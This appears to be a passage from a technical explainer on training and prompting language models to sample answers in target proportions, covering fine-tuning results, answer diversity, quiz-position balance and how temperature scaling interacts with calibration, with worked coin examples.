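Baldelli and colleagues found that soft-target and hard-target training gave similar sampling results when both ran for about the same number of steps. The choice between them may therefore depend on whether the possible answers can be listed, since hard-target training needs only examples drawn in the right proportions.

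Averaged over the 12 models, the estimated score on the arithmetic test fell from 0.645 to 0.529 after training with soft targets and to 0.551 with hard targets. GPT-OSS-20B lost nearly all its ability on these problems, while Qwen3-14B did about as well as before. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning discouraged the models from working through problems. Because the original weights don't change, a developer could load the adapter only for requests that need random sampling and use the original model for arithmetic.

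### From numbers to open-ended requests

Training on numbers also changed how the models answered 102 requests such as "Name a random city". The share of distinct answers in 100 calls rose for 8 of the 12 models but fell for the smallest Qwen3 model and both Llama models. For Gemma-3-27B, it rose from 5.8% to 40.1% with soft targets.

More variety did not always bring the right proportions. When asked for a random weekday, Qwen3-14B gave "Wednesday" on 80% of calls before training and about 40% afterward. If all seven days should be equally likely, the right share is about 14%. The prompt for a random city doesn't specify how often each city should appear, so the wider range of answers can't show that the proportions are right.

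In the quiz test, the target was for the right answer to appear equally often at A, B, C and D. Training with soft targets reduced the total variation distance from equal shares from 0.166 to 0.061 among GPT-OSS-20B's readable questions, but the share of replies that contained a readable question fell from 100% to 21%. If unreadable replies count as a fifth outcome with a target of 0, the distance after training is 0.788, so the training made this model much worse at the task. For Qwen3-14B, every question remained readable and the distance fell from 0.284 to 0.184.

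Zhang and others (2024) had already trained models towards target distributions, using lists of fruits, countries, dates, baby names and similar items, with every item equally likely. Baldelli and colleagues reproduced that training and found that it improved number sampling less than their own method did, probably because it included no uneven targets. They also compared the two methods on list categories that neither had trained on, and each method gave the more even spread of answers for two of the four models. Lists are therefore suitable training data for equal choices among named things, but mathematical distributions are better suited to uneven targets.

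### Whether the remedies change calibration

Correcting the proportions may also affect a model's calibration. Using an external random number doesn't alter the model, so its calibration on other questions can't change. The developer needs to test calibration before and after only if they also change the prompt for those questions.

Misaki and Akiba did not measure confidence calibration with or without String Seed of Thought. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so any effect is limited to calls that include the instruction. Misaki and Akiba warn against using it on questions with one right answer, where it could distract the model. It could also lower accuracy if the model used the string to choose between a more likely and a less likely answer, since choosing each answer in proportion to its probability is right less often than always giving the more likely one.

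*Verbalized Sampling* reports no loss of factual accuracy, but accuracy can stay the same while a model becomes overconfident. The word "probability" in the prompt is also ambiguous, since it could mean how often to give an answer or how likely the answer is to be correct. These numbers can be very different, as the example of the two physics laureates showed. Software needs the first number to draw an answer, but a user deciding whether to trust that answer needs the second.

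Baldelli and colleagues also report no test of confidence calibration for Calibration Fine-Tuning, despite the method's name. The omission matters more here because an active adapter can affect every reply. They did measure perplexity (log loss per token, converted to a different scale) on ordinary text. It stayed the same or improved for 11 of the 12 models with soft targets, which makes it unlikely that training simply flattened all the token probabilities. But log loss combines several kinds of error, and predicting ordinary text is a different task from judging whether a factual answer is right.

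The training could change calibration in either direction. If a model gives more varied answers to factual questions after training, agreement among its replies will fall. That would reduce overconfidence in a model that used to repeat wrong answers, but it could make a well-calibrated model underconfident. The confidence a model states might not change. To find out, a developer would have to ask the same factual questions before and after training, and compare accuracy and expected calibration error for each source of confidence the product uses.

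### Why rescaling confidence leaves the answers unchanged

The usual correction for overconfidence happens after the model has produced an answer. A program looks up how often past answers with the same confidence were right and replaces the model's confidence with that rate. If answers with 97% confidence were right 70% of the time, the user sees the same answer with 70% confidence instead.

Suppose the target for a coin is 30% heads and 70% tails, and the model gives "heads" a token probability of 0.03 and "tails" 0.97. It will answer "heads" on about 3% of calls, a distance of 0.27 from the target. Showing the user 70% instead of 97% next to "tails" corrects the confidence, but the model still answers "heads" on about 3% of calls.

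The proportions change only if the software draws answers from the rescaled probabilities. With temperature scaling, that means dividing the logits by the fitted temperature before the draw. If a developer had fitted a temperature of 1.5 to factual questions, using it to generate answers would raise the share of heads from 3% to 9%. Reaching 30% would take a temperature of about 4.1. There is no reason to expect the temperature that corrects confidence to also correct the proportions of heads and tails.

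A temperature that fits one coin can be wrong for another. If the model again gives 0.03 to heads and 0.97 to tails, but the target is 10% heads, a temperature of 4.1 still produces 30% heads. This increases the distance from the target from 0.07 to 0.20.

Sampling at the higher temperature also affects factual answers. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the right answer to a question and 0.1 to a wrong one. At a temperature of 4.1, it gives the right answer on only 63% of calls. Its accuracy has changed, so a calibration score measured at the old temperature no longer applies.

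A developer can avoid this by separating the probabilities from the choice of answer. The model writes out the probabilities, and a program corrects them using past results. For a simulated coin, the software then draws from the corrected probabilities. For a factual question, it returns the most likely answer and shows the corrected probability as the confidence.
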